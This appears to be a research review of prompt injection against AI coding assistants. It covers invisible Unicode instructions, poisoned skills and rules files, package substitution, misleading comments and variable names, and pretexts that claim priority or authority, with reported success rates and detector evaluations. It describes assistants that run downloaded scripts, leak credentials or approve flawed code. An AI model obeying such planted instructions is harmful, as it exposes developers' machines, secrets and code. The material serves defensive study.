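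An attacker can also put a hint in the file that contains the hidden instructions, although Graves reserves the hinted conditions for an "active" attacker who can influence the surrounding prompt, for example through a tool description. In Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, a short visible phrase in the file asked the assistant to decode and run what followed, which made the attack more reliable. Without such a hint, hidden instructions worked less reliably than plain text, because the Claude models behind Amazon Q sometimes refused them. Amazon reported a fix on 8 August 2025.

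An attacker who controls only a file can therefore include a hint in it, so 11 percent is not an upper limit on that attacker's success. The hint is visible, however, so a careful reviewer might question it. It might also work less often in a file than in the system prompt, where Graves put it.

Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, from February 2026, describes the most informative case for the whole chain. It concerns *skills*, folders of instructions that an assistant loads when a task needs them. Rehberger took a skill on security practices from OpenAI's curated collection and added instructions in tag characters. When a user invoked the skill in Claude Code with automatic approval for shell commands on, the assistant printed a test phrase and ran a shell command that downloaded and executed a script from the internet. The attack also worked in GitHub Copilot with a Claude 4.5 model.

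When Rehberger repeated the demonstration on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible characters and refused. He did not know whether Anthropic had deliberately added a protection. A check around the same time found no such protection for skills in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The outcome therefore depended on the product and the week as well as the model, so a success rate for "Claude" would mean little without a product and a date.

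### Effects without a hidden message

Invisible characters can change a model's behaviour even when they encode no text. Gao and colleagues appended long rows of variation selectors with no encoded message to 50 harmful questions. An automated search repeatedly altered the selectors and kept the changes that made the model more likely to begin its reply as if complying. With these rows, four open models gave harmful answers to between 80 and 100 percent of the questions, compared with between 0 and 12 percent without them.

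Random selectors also raised the rate, to 16 percent on Vicuna and 28 percent on Mistral, but had little or no effect on the two Llama models. The search therefore accounted for most of the attack's success. An analysis of one example suggested that the selectors drew the model's attention away from the harmful words that had prompted it to refuse.

The researchers also tested prompt injection, which had a 100 percent success rate on all four models. In their example, however, the row of invisible characters made the models follow an injected task that a reviewer could have read, including its order to ignore the previous instructions.

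These results are less alarming for coding assistants than they look from the percentages alone. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and had 7 to 13 billion parameters. Each search took up to 10,000 steps and needed the probabilities the model assigned to its possible first words. Even a successful row could need several attempts before the model complied. The rows in the jailbreak tests were 800 to 1,200 characters long, so any program that checks for them can detect them easily.

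In an older experiment, Wen and colleagues asked three OpenAI models whether each of 300 JavaScript solutions to programming exercises matched its description. The right answer was always yes. They then altered the code in four ways that left its appearance unchanged: reversed text with a bidirectional control, zero-width characters between letters, extra letters followed by backspace characters, and look-alike letters. On clean code, all three models were right every time. On altered code, the two versions of GPT-3.5 got gradually worse as the alterations increased. GPT-4o answered no almost every time, even when only a fifth of the code was altered. It gave 10 to 15 correct answers in 1,500 for each type of alteration.

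Wen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had given GPT-4o guardrails that detect special characters and reject the code. They concede that their design cannot establish why GPT-4o said no, since the models could answer only yes or no. GPT-4o may instead have taken the question literally. Much of the altered code would no longer run, because a JavaScript interpreter processes the stored characters and not their appearance, so "no" was arguably the better answer. When a coding assistant reviews changes from strangers, rejecting such code is safer than guessing what the author meant.

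### Evidence from newer models

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have released several newer models since those in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, and the later evidence consists mostly of single demonstrations and small tests. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* found that Gemini 3 still followed instructions hidden in tag characters in Google's Antigravity editor, and that this often seemed to bypass its guardrails. Google had not addressed the behaviour in the model or its API, so other products built on Gemini inherited it. More capable models are not automatically safer, because the ability to handle unusual encodings also lets them read hidden instructions.

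In June 2026, Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* tested twelve chat assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on web pages containing a hidden instruction. One assistant obeyed it and three warned the user. The hidden text was openly presented as an instruction, which made it easy to recognise. The test covered hidden text on web pages in general, so it does not measure whether current models decode invisible Unicode.

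*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) tested hidden PDF text instead of special characters, so there was nothing to decode. Howard gave Claude and Codex an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for worked answers. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge, but the file also contained another problem that only software extracting the text would find. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document, and both solved the hidden problem anyway. Detecting the hidden text didn't protect the user, because one more algebra problem looked like part of the assignment.

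## Plausible instructions that steer the code

Claude and Codex solved the hidden algebra problem because it looked like part of the assignment. An attacker whose text fits a task that well may not need to hide it. In semantic hijacking, a term from Pillar Security's 2025 write-up, the attacker's wording changes which implementation looks right to the model. The text uses no hidden characters and doesn't openly conflict with the developer's request. A developer who asks for a login page still gets one, but the attacker's wording has influenced how the model builds it.

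The attacker's text can be a rule to prefer an insecure option or to replace one software package with another. It can also be ordinary-looking code whose names or comments mislead the model.

### Rules that prefer an insecure option

A standing instruction can make the model prefer an unsafe way of storing passwords, checking a login or building a database query.

In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested this with ChatGPT's Custom Instructions, a setting whose text ChatGPT adds to every prompt. Their attacker has the victim's password and enters instructions there that favour insecure code. These instructions produced vulnerabilities from 13 standard classes. The researchers found them much easier to write than a jailbreak, because the model has less reason to refuse to write vulnerable code than malware. In a user study of eight people with programming and security experience,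 seven did not notice the flaws.

Eight people are too few for a reliable rate. The attack was also easier to hide than one in a rules file, which anyone with access to the repository can open. ChatGPT doesn't show Custom Instructions during normal use, and in June 2025 it didn't notify users when someone changed them.

### Rules that substitute a package

Most programs rely on *packages*, ready-made code that other people publish. Python developers usually install them from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a registry where anyone can publish. Coding assistants sometimes import packages that don't exist, an error called *package hallucination*. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for someone to install the package.

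In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) made models produce a package name chosen by the attacker. They added a recommendation for an invented package to a skill, the kind of instruction folder Rehberger used in his tag-character test. The package was meant to replace requests, a popular Python library for fetching web pages. On one set of machine-written tasks, a plain recommendation put the invented name into 61 to 88 percent of answers from three Qwen2.5-Coder models, but only 7 to 12 percent from two general-purpose models. On popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, the Qwen rates were 22 to 28 percent.

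An automated search for better wording raised the attack's success rate on the machine-written tasks to 100 percent for the largest Qwen model and from 7 to 79 percent for Llama 3.1. The researchers describe the edits as subtle, but for these results they switched off the part of the scoring that rewarded stealth. They also tested only open models and did not carry the attack beyond the generated code to the installation of a malicious package.

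In one side experiment, the attack never succeeded when the researchers removed the package name from the planted text or heavily obscured it. The attacker therefore has to leave a more or less recognisable name in the file, which a reviewer can look up.

### PackHallu: package substitution in working assistants

*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests package substitution on complete coding assistants, including Claude Code and Cursor. Its method, PackHallu, adds a passage to an ordinary rules file so that the assistant imports the attacker's package instead of a well-known one.

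The attacker wants the assistant to import the planted package whenever a task would normally call for the real one. The attacker also wants the passage to be stealthy, which to the researchers means that it is meaningful text and therefore harder to detect.

In this threat model, the attacker doesn't know which assistant or model the developer uses, its system prompt, the developer's request or the other files in the project. But the attacker has a harmless rules file to alter, can publish the altered file and the package, and can run models locally.

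The attacker can't watch the developer's assistant, so PackHallu refines the wording on a stand-in, a language model that acts as a coding assistant on practice tasks. The same model then criticises and rewrites the passage, and the search keeps the versions that work best on the stand-in. A full run took 24 to 30 hours on at most two graphics cards.

The published examples are "stealthy" only in that they consist of readable sentences. They use capital letters, call the change mandatory and forbid the original package, so a reviewer who opened the file would probably notice them.

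The experiments covered eight assistants and 13 models, with all confirmation steps switched off. The researchers built a harmless double of each of ten real packages, which worked like the original and printed a message when used. They put the doubles on a private registry so that assistants could install them. The import rate below is the share of tasks in which the assistant imported the double, counting only tasks where it imported the real package when the rules file was clean.

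With the open-source assistant OpenHands and five open models, the import rate averaged 79 percent over five packages. In 68 percent of cases, by a stricter count, the code also ran and called the double. However, these runs gave the attacker the same assistant and model for practice as the developer was using, which is more than the researchers' own assumptions allow. The more realistic test used wording refined on one combination, OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder-30B, against different assistants running different models:

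| Assistant and model | pandas | numpy | matplotlib | scipy | seaborn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 59.0% | 31.0% | 41.0% | 37.7% | 52.2% |
| Cursor, automatic choice | 98.0% | 79.2% | 93.0% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 95.7% | 85.0% | 92.0% | 81.4% | 87.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.9% | 75.3% | 93.9% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

Newer models were not generally harder to steer. In OpenHands, GPT-5.5 imported the double in 98 percent of pandas tasks and 39 percent of numpy tasks. Wang and colleagues found that models better at the coding tasks tended to be easier to steer, and they suggest that these models follow rules files more faithfully.

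The researchers read all 87 of Claude Code's numpy runs. It used the double in 27, including three in which it had identified the passage as an attack in its reasoning. It refused in 16 runs and used numpy without comment in 11. In the remaining 33, it tried to import the double, found it missing and went back to numpy without trying to install it. If the double had already been on the machine, Claude Code might have used it in as many as 60 of the 87 runs, so the 31 percent in the table is partly due to the package being missing.

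Most of these tasks asked for a single new file. On 43 tasks that required changes to existing projects, the import rate was only 18.6 percent, or eight tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger amount of surrounding code, which makes the planted passage a smaller share of the context. People working on existing projects are the most likely to have a rules file, so this may be the most relevant figure in the study for them, though 43 tasks is a small sample.

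Some of the other figures should be read with care. For OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder-30B, the numpy import rate is 81.8 percent in one table and 24.7 percent in another that appears to describe the same setup. The researchers also report a fivefold improvement over an older attack that averaged 15 percent, but TAP, a stronger automated search method in their comparison, averages about 45 percent when calculated from their results.

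The comparison also includes a quieter version of the attack, a plain sentence, repeated three times, that asks for one package in place of another. Its success rate averaged about 14 percent, far below the rates that a plain recommendation reached with the Qwen models in *Trust Me, Import This*. The difference may come from the length of the input. In OpenHands, even PackHallu's passage made up just 1 percent of nearly 14,000 tokens, and a polite sentence is easily lost in that much text. On this evidence, an attacker who wants a high success rate in a full assistant may have to give up the moderate tone that makes a rule look innocent.

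The researchers then tried five existing detectors on 100 ordinary rules files and 100 altered copies. A classifier called ProtectAI-DeBERTa missed every altered copy. Meta's PromptGuard missed 46, and DataSentinel missed 49. PromptArmor, which asks a language model (here GPT-5) whether a text contains an injection, missed 20 but wrongly flagged 34 of the ordinary files. PIShield, which examines a model's internal activity, missed 21 and wrongly flagged 11.

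The false alarms are understandable. A rules file consists of instructions, so a detector built to find instructions in data will find them in every benign file. The misses are more surprising, given how insistently the planted passages were worded.

### From a rule to an installed package

Package substitution leaves visible traces at several stages. Suppose a contributor to the project that displays a library's opening hours has published a package called openhours-demo. The package, invented for this example, only formats times.

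1. **The rule.** The contributor adds a line to AGENTS.md saying that the site formats all times with openhours-demo so that every page looks the same. A reviewer could look the package up and find that it is four days old and belongs to the person proposing the rule.
2. **The import.** A developer asks the assistant to add Sunday hours to the home page. Python has its own tools for formatting times, which the assistant would normally use. Because of the rule, it writes a line importing openhours-demo. The new line appears near the top of the changed file, where a reviewer could ask why the page needs another package.
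3. **The installation.** The assistant runs the page, gets an error because the package is missing and requests an install command. If the assistant is set to ask first, the developer sees the name again before anything is installed. This is the last chance to stop code from openhours-demo running on the developer's machine.
4. **The record.** The assistant adds openhours-demo to requirements.txt, the file that lists the packages a Python project needs. A reviewer could notice the extra line there. If nobody does, the next developer installs the package along with all the others and never makes a separate decision about it.

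An assistant is also less likely to object to a package once it is on the project's dependency list. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested install instructions in several places. Every assistant treated the instruction as suspicious when it came from an error message, in part because the package was missing from the project's own lists. The same models did not show this caution when the instruction came from a requirements.txt or a README.

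### Comments and names that mislead

An attacker can also steer the model from inside the source code. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) placed insecure instructions in code comments and asked ten open models to complete the code. Between 77 and 92 percent of the completions contained a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 2 to 5 percent on ordinary coding tasks. Models trained to follow instructions did about as badly as models without that training.

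The gap probably exaggerates the effect of the comments, because the two conditions used different tasks. The tasks with planted comments targeted known types of web vulnerability, which models often introduce even without an attack. Munir and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which about 40 percent of GitHub Copilot's completions in security-relevant situations had weaknesses with no attacker involved. A fairer comparison would have used the same tasks with the comments removed. The models were also small, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and were not run inside a coding assistant.

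In one example in the paper, which the researchers did not count as a measurement, the much newer model DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request to write code that lets a user's input set administrator attributes. It wrote the code when the same aim appeared as a to-do comment in a file it was completing. Such comments are common in real projects, and coding assistants are meant to do the work they describe.

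*XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes *cross-origin context poisoning*, an attack that works without any instruction to the model, even in a comment. It exploits the way an assistant combines code by several people into one prompt without marking who wrote what. An attacker with permission to change the project's code renames variables or functions. The program behaves exactly as before, but the assistant's suggestions get worse.

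The researchers demonstrated this on GitHub Copilot in a Python web application. A developer asked for a page that searches a collection of questions, and Copilot wrote safe code. When the researchers renamed one variable from USE_RAW_QUERIES to RAW_QUERIES, Copilot answered the same request with code that was vulnerable to SQL injection. It did so consistently across several sessions, and moving the variable to another file didn't prevent it. The researchers reported the problem, and this particular example no longer works.

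In a broader test, the researchers gave eight models short programming problems, each with three solved problems as context. A program changed names in the solved problems until the model's previously correct answer failed a test. On the HumanEval+ benchmark, this broke 82 percent of GPT-4.1's correct answers and 92 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Some of the bugs were small, such as a function that failed only on lists with one item.

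In a harder version, the new answer had to work but fail a security test. The program succeeded with 50 percent of GPT-4.1's answers and 40 percent of Claude's. In the three cases that Štorek and colleagues examined closely, the model had left out a safety check, such as input validation. A missing check is hard to catch in review because there is no suspicious line to find.

These percentages show how often a harmful renaming exists, not how often an attacker could use one. The security version took thousands of attempts per problem on average, and the program knew the exact prompt and tested every answer. A real attacker would have to predict what the developer will ask and which files the assistant will gather, then commit one renaming without knowing whether it would work. The prompts also told the models to follow the naming style of the examples, which drew attention to the altered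 names. The researchers expect the larger contexts of real assistants to strengthen the attack, but PackHallu's weak results on existing projects suggest that more surrounding code might dilute it.

Attackers can also place misleading material outside the project. *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* (2025) describes code examples published online containing a crafted sequence. An assistant that consulted one wrote code with a memory error that an attacker could exploit.

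### Whether semantic hijacking is a separate technique

Munir and colleagues correctly classify their planted comments as indirect prompt injection. A malicious package rule is also indirect prompt injection, so "semantic hijacking" may just be a new name for the same attack with less suspicious instructions.

Indirect prompt injection means that an instruction reaches the model in material a third party wrote, while semantic hijacking means that text changes the model's understanding of the task. Many attacks are both, but the instruction in jqwik's output to delete the project's tests was a prompt injection that was not disguised as part of anyone's task. The renamed variable in *XOXO* blended in with the task and contained no instruction.

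Polite wording doesn't reliably tell them apart. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, describe an attack with a very similar name, "Semantic Compliance Hijacking". They rewrote harmful aims as dry compliance rules in a skill, with no code for a scanner to recognise. The assistant wrote and ran the harmful code itself, and in the most vulnerable setup it leaked credentials in 78 percent of trials. Two scanners caught none of the first versions. A developer who asked for a summary of recent changes would get one, but the plausible-sounding rules would also lead the assistant to leak credentials.

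A more useful test is to imagine removing the attacker's contribution from the result. The summary is still complete without the leak, so the leak was an addition, as was Pillar's script tag. The library's page can't format its times without openhours-demo, because the package has replaced part of the answer. Replacements are harder to notice, since the developer did ask for something to do that job.

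The test doesn't settle every case. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) describes planted instructions that are derived from the agent's own goal and present an optional action as a required one. In one example, an agent is settling travel expenses, and the planted text makes sending a confirmation letter to a particular mailbox look like the next step. The letter is an addition to the task, but an agent that believes the text would consider the task unfinished without it. PackHallu is hard to classify for a different reason. It replaces one package with another, as semantic hijacking would, but some of its passages include a claim of priority over all other instructions, which is an open conflict.

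The distinction is still worth having, because refusal training and command approval do little against an insecure function that looks like ordinary code.

Defenders also have to tell harmful preferences from merely bad ones, because rules files written in good faith contain plenty of bad advice. Sun and colleagues found one that required one capitalization style for component names and later required another, with the same name as the example both times. They count such contradictions as a security concern because they make the generated code less predictable. A rule that recommends an outdated encryption method would read the same whether it came from an attacker or from someone who learned the method twenty years ago and never checked it again.

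A reviewer therefore has to look for evidence beyond the wording of the instruction. If it requires a package, the reviewer can find out who controls the package and whether that person also proposed the rule. An unfamiliar name proves little by itself, because many companies require their own packages that outsiders haven't heard of. An outdated encryption method has no owner to look up, so the reviewer can only check whether the stated reason is true. A renamed variable provides even less evidence, since programmers rename things every day.

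The author's motive often makes no difference to the immediate repair, since an insecure method needs replacing whoever recommended it. It matters afterwards, because a malicious rule is a reason to inspect everything else the same person contributed. With a package, motive matters from the start, because the owner can publish a harmful version months after a reviewer finds the current one harmless.

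## False reasons and false authority inside planted instructions

A planted rule about packages can look like a project convention because the developer's task needs some package anyway. But a refactoring job doesn't require a new user account or a compressed copy of the home folder, so an attacker who wants either must give the assistant another reason to act. This is usually a *pretext*, a false statement about why the project needs the action, who ordered it or when it must happen. Such a pretext is a jailbreak narrative inside an indirect prompt injection.

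### What a pretext claims

Pretexts draw on four kinds of statement, and each affects a different decision by the model.

A false reason affects whether the model refuses. In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) planted malicious instructions in skills. One instruction, in a skill for making presentations, told the assistant to back up every edited document to "our central server", which belonged to the attacker. In a skill for Python projects, the seventh guideline described an encryption procedure for data security. An assistant that followed it would have locked the user's files, sent the passwords to the attacker and deleted the originals. Attacks in the benchmark succeeded up to 80 percent of the time with leading models.

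A model can't simply reject reasons like the one given for the backup order, because many companies do require backups. The researchers could make the same order legitimate by adding a policy to the system prompt that authorised it, or a violation by adding one that forbade it. Without either policy, the assistant has only the attacker's account of what the company wants.

A claim of authority affects which source the model attributes the instruction to. The text may imitate a system message or a notice from the project's maintainers or an internal audit.

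A claim of priority affects whether the model acts on an instruction during the current task. A model could accept an instruction as genuine and still ignore it because it is unrelated to refactoring.

Along with its security story, Pillar's hidden rule included a request for silence, which affects what the assistant tells the developer afterwards. Attackers may not always need such a request. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted malicious code in real projects and gave coding assistants ordinary tasks in them. When they asked Codex to run a project's tests, the attack often succeeded, and Codex warned the user less often than when installing the project.

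In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) met similar obstacles in a related attack, which plants text in a document to make an assistant save a false memory about its user. They had one language model write the planted text and another diagnose why attempts failed. Possible diagnoses included that the assistant had ignored the text, treated it as untrusted document content or found nothing in it about the user.

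One phrase can combine several of these claims. "Company policy" is both a reason and a claim of authority, and "mandatory" suggests authority as well as priority. This makes it hard to tell which claim causes a model to follow the instruction.

### AIShellJack: 314 planted commands

The main evidence comes from AIShellJack, the test framework that Liu and colleagues built for *Your AI, My Shell*. They based its 314 Linux payloads on Atomic Red Team, an open library of attack commands that security teams use to test their monitoring. Each command corresponds to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and the payloads cover 70 of these techniques.

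The payloads mostly described an action in words and left the assistant to work out the command. The researchers also removed words such as "adversary" and "exfiltration", which might have triggered a refusal. A description of compressing stolen data before sending it out became a plain request to compress a folder.

The researchers put every description into the same template. It had a heading in capitals that marked the step as mandatory and first, followed by a sentence that gave debugging as the reason and required the assistant to finish the step before starting other work. They added this text to rules files from a popular public collection and opened each file with a suitable project. They then asked the assistant to refactor the code according to the rules and recorded its commands for up to 180 seconds. They ran each test once, with automatic approval on in both editors, Cursor and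 GitHub Copilot.

In Cursor's Auto mode, which chooses the model itself, success rates ranged from 66.9 to 84.1 percent across five projects in TypeScript, Python, C++ and JavaScript. On the TypeScript project, the researchers also compared editors and models:

| Editor and model | Attack succeeded | Ran only unrelated commands | Ran no commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Auto mode | 83.4% | 4.5% | 12.1% |
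| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 11.5% | 13.1% |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 8.0% | 24.8% |
| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% | 21.3% | 26.8% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 44.9% | 11.5% |

In the few remaining cases, the assistant began the attack but did not finish. (Liu and colleagues also give 76.8 percent for Cursor with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 73.9 percent in the table is probably right, because it adds up to 100 with the failures.)

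Gemini 2.5 Pro followed far more of the planted instructions in Cursor than in Copilot, so the editor around a model can matter as much as the model. In Copilot, the model most often ran ordinary development commands and did not act on the planted step. The researchers could not record the assistants' conversations at this scale, so the figures don't separate refusals from instructions that the assistant passed over.

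Success also varied with the attacker's aim. In Auto mode, 91.1 percent of the payloads for exploring a system worked, compared with 55.6 percent of those for sending data out, though there were only nine of the latter. The survey *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) misreports this by presenting the overall range of 41 to 84 percent as a range across aims, with sending data out at the top. That aim had the lowest rate of the eleven categories.

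### What counts as a successful attack

An *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the model did what the attacker wanted. Each study has its own definition of an attempt and of how much the model has to do for an attempt to count as a success.

AIShellJack used a lenient rule to decide whether an attack had succeeded. A program split the expected command and the commands the assistant ran into words, then counted matches, treating 26 pairs such as curl and wget as equivalent. An attack counted as successful if at least a fifth of the expected words matched, or if even one matching word was not on a list of common setup commands such as cd and mkdir. Liu and colleagues argue that running even part of a malicious command shows that the attacker has influenced the assistant, and that a missing file or the time limit could have stopped the rest.

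Two researchers independently read 339 of the 2,826 results, chosen at random, and found that the program's rule had classified 99.1 percent of them correctly. In 89.6 percent of the successful attacks, the assistant had carried out the whole intended action. If that share held everywhere, the highest success rate would fall from 84.1 percent to about 75 percent if only complete attacks counted.

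The study lacks runs with clean rules files, which would show how often refactoring alone produces a matching command. In the TypeScript project, Cursor ran the file-search command `find` 35 times, although only eight payloads called for it. Such coincidences are unlikely to explain much of the result, because the two readers manually judged each command in its context.

Other studies count successful attacks by different, sometimes stricter, rules. Zhu and colleagues counted an attack only if their own server received a secret they had placed in the project. For their most openly harmful instructions, Schmotz and colleagues report both the share of all runs that succeeded and the share of instructions that succeeded at least once in five varied runs. The second rate was above 50 percent for most models. It is more relevant to an attacker who can plant the same instruction in many places,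 while the first is more relevant to a developer wondering about a single session. Because the rules differ, an assistant with a 60 percent rate under one rule may be safer than an assistant with a 40 percent rate under another.

### Testing the pretext one part at a time

Liu and colleagues also tested different versions of the template, and this small experiment is the best direct evidence on which part of a pretext matters. They ran each of the 20 data-collection payloads once per version in Cursor's Auto mode.

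| Version of the planted text | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Priority heading and debugging reason | 15 of 20 |
| Priority heading alone | 17 of 20 |
| Debugging reason alone | 0 of 20 |
| Minimal context | 1 of 20 |
| Different position in the file | 19 of 20 |

In this test, the claim of priority mattered. The attack worked at least as well without the debugging reason, and it never worked with that reason alone.

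This fits poorly with the researchers' later description of the attack. In *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu and colleagues write that an assistant may mistake neutral language about debugging for a legitimate project requirement. But their example sentence also tells the assistant to act before any other work. Judging by their experiment, that command may have more effect than the language about debugging.

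### What twenty single runs can show

Twenty runs can be enough to reveal a large gap. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying rates that fit the result, is 0 to 16 percent for 0 successes in 20, 53 to 89 percent for 15, and 64 to 95 percent for 17. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between the heading alone and the reason alone. The gap between 15 and 17 is too small to show that the debugging story made the attack weaker. With the full template, the same 20 payloads produced between 10 and 19 successes, depending on which of the five projects was tested.

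*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested an assistant based on GPT-4o-mini on 20 office tasks, such as looking up a calendar entry, with an order planted in the first tool result. The order succeeded 5 times when written as a plain note, 12 times when it imitated an urgent system update or an administrator's override, and 15 times when it told the model that it was now in a data-relay mode. The difference between 5 and 12 narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054).

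Rashidi concludes that no difference in wording was significant, but he tested each version only against the one that claimed authority. Using the same test to compare the version that succeeded 15 times with the one that succeeded 5 times gives a p-value of about 0.004, so his results suggest that wording did matter for this older model. Twenty runs were too few to show whether a gap of 35 percentage points was real, but the gap in Liu and colleagues' test was 85 points.

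Some other doubts about the AIShellJack result would remain even after more runs. The heading claimed priority, but it also stood out from the surrounding text, made the step its own section and called it mandatory. Any of these features could have produced the effect.

The time limit is another possible explanation. Recording stopped after three minutes, and an assistant that read the instruction without the heading might have left it until after the refactoring, so some of the zeros could be delays. Cursor's Auto mode may also have chosen different models for different versions, which adds uncertainty.

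The payloads also had little need for a false reason, since a model is unlikely to refuse a request to compress a folder when every suspicious word has been removed. A false reason might matter more when the action looks dangerous, as a demonstration in the same paper suggests. Cursor followed a rule that gave debugging as the reason for sending the project's API keys to an outside server. The rule said that the command must run, but it had no priority heading and placed the step after the coding work. This was a single success, but it shows that a pretext can work without claiming priority over other tasks.

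### Whether the developer's request matters

Liu and colleagues also varied the developer's request while keeping the same 20 payloads. They tried dropping the reference to the rules file, asking for a different kind of change, and asking for a rewritten README. Between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded each time, and they conclude that the developer's wording hardly matters.

Zhu and colleagues found that the attack's success rate varied widely by task in 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4. The attack succeeded in 45.5 percent of runs for running the tests, 24.9 percent for installing the project, 14.8 percent for adding a feature and 8.6 percent for fixing a bug.

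The two results are compatible because the attacks reach the assistant differently. Cursor's assistant found and used the rules file whatever the developer had asked for. In Zhu and colleagues' projects, the attacker had planted code that did nothing until the assistant ran the file containing it. A request for a bug fix may never lead the assistant to run that file, but it does little to prevent an attack through the rules file.

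### Moving the same words to a different place

Liu and colleagues tested products and models from mid-2025. The closest follow-up with newer models is *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), which tests attacks on assistants that automatically review proposed code changes on GitHub, using real workflows in temporary repositories. An outsider can attack such a reviewer by writing instructions in the description of the proposed change or by including a rules file among the changed files. In the tested setups, the assistant loaded that file as trusted guidance before starting the review, even though no maintainer had accepted it.

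One of the two rules-file attacks made the assistant reveal an access token or key. In the other, a proposed change contained a security flaw, and the rules file told the reviewer not to comment on that kind of code, falsely claiming that a separate security team handled it. Claude pointed out the flaw without the file, but with the file in place it reported only minor issues and described the flawed code as handled appropriately.

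The table counts attacks that succeeded, not runs. Each attack ran five times per model.

| Model | Text in a description or issue | Rules file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
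| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Claims of authority in a description did little against most of these models. One description included a fake internal audit notice with an instruction for the reviewer to approve the change. It worked on GPT-4o-mini and the two Gemini Flash models and failed on the other six. An issue that presented token theft as a credential audit failed against both Claude and Gemini.

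The same instructions were much more effective in a rules file. With all three Gemini models, an order to recover a secret key failed in every run when it was placed in the description and succeeded in every run when it was placed in the rules file. The workflow already gives a rules file the authority that an attacker has to claim in a description. Liu and colleagues recorded a similar reply from Gemini 2.5 Pro in Cursor. The model called a planted change to the login settings "a sensitive operation" but attributed it to "your instructions in .cursorrules", as if the developer had written them.

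Isbarov and colleagues checked whether their results depended on exact wording. For each location, a language model wrote ten paraphrases of each of two attacks, and the researchers ran every paraphrase once with Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 paraphrases in the rules file succeeded, while none of the 20 in the description did.

This is consistent with the wording test in *Your AI, My Shell*. The paraphrases kept the attacker's goal and changed the phrasing, the order of the sections and the harmless text around the instruction. *Your AI, My Shell* didn't test whether the attack still worked with a claim removed. A rules file may give an instruction enough authority that many phrasings work, while an instruction that seems unrelated to the task may still need a supporting claim.

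The effect of location also depends on the platform. When the researchers repeated the token theft with Claude Code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, it also succeeded in all five runs with the instructions planted in the description. They suspect the assistant there treats both kinds of text alike, but did not confirm this.

### Rewording attacks on newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the wording test on 2026 models. The closest is Wang and colleagues' package study, in which insistent passages worked far better than a plain request. That agrees with the AIShellJack result, although the insistent passages differed from the plain request in much more than their claim of priority. Override language can also backfire, as it did with some models in Graves's test of hidden text.

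In *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*, Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026) reworded attacks from *Skill-Inject* and tested them on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. One version presented the malicious instruction as a precondition for using the skill, to give it the skill's authority. Another told the assistant to give the planted instructions equal priority, and cited a file that did not exist. The original wording succeeded in 55.8 percent of 43 combinations of task and attack. The success rate rose to 81.4 percent with the false precondition and to 76.7 percent with the claim of equal priority.

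Both increases probably overstate the effect of the new wording. The researchers chose these 43 combinations because the reworded attacks did well on them. The higher figures also appear to count a combination as vulnerable if either the old or the new wording worked. If so, rewording could not have lowered them. The increases still show that a model's refusal of one version is little evidence that it will refuse the next.

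An attacker sometimes needs neither authority nor urgency. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), researchers got assistants to download attacker-controlled repositories. One contained a crude fake system message ordering any AI agent to run a command. Another had an ordinary-looking README whose section on safe testing led the assistant to run a script. Neither text's content caused any of the six assistants, which included Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot, to refuse.

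### How far the figures have moved

AIShellJack's percentages and GitInject's counts can't be combined into a single figure for how much the assistants have improved since mid-2025. AIShellJack tried 314 commands once each, while GitInject tried two rules-file attacks five times each, in a different kind of product and with a different set of models. Within GitInject, however, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both rules-file attacks, which had worked on every older Claude and GPT model in the comparison. Both attacks still worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

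An attack's failure in all five test runs is weak evidence of safety. Isbarov and colleagues calculate that this result is consistent with a success rate of up to 43 percent.

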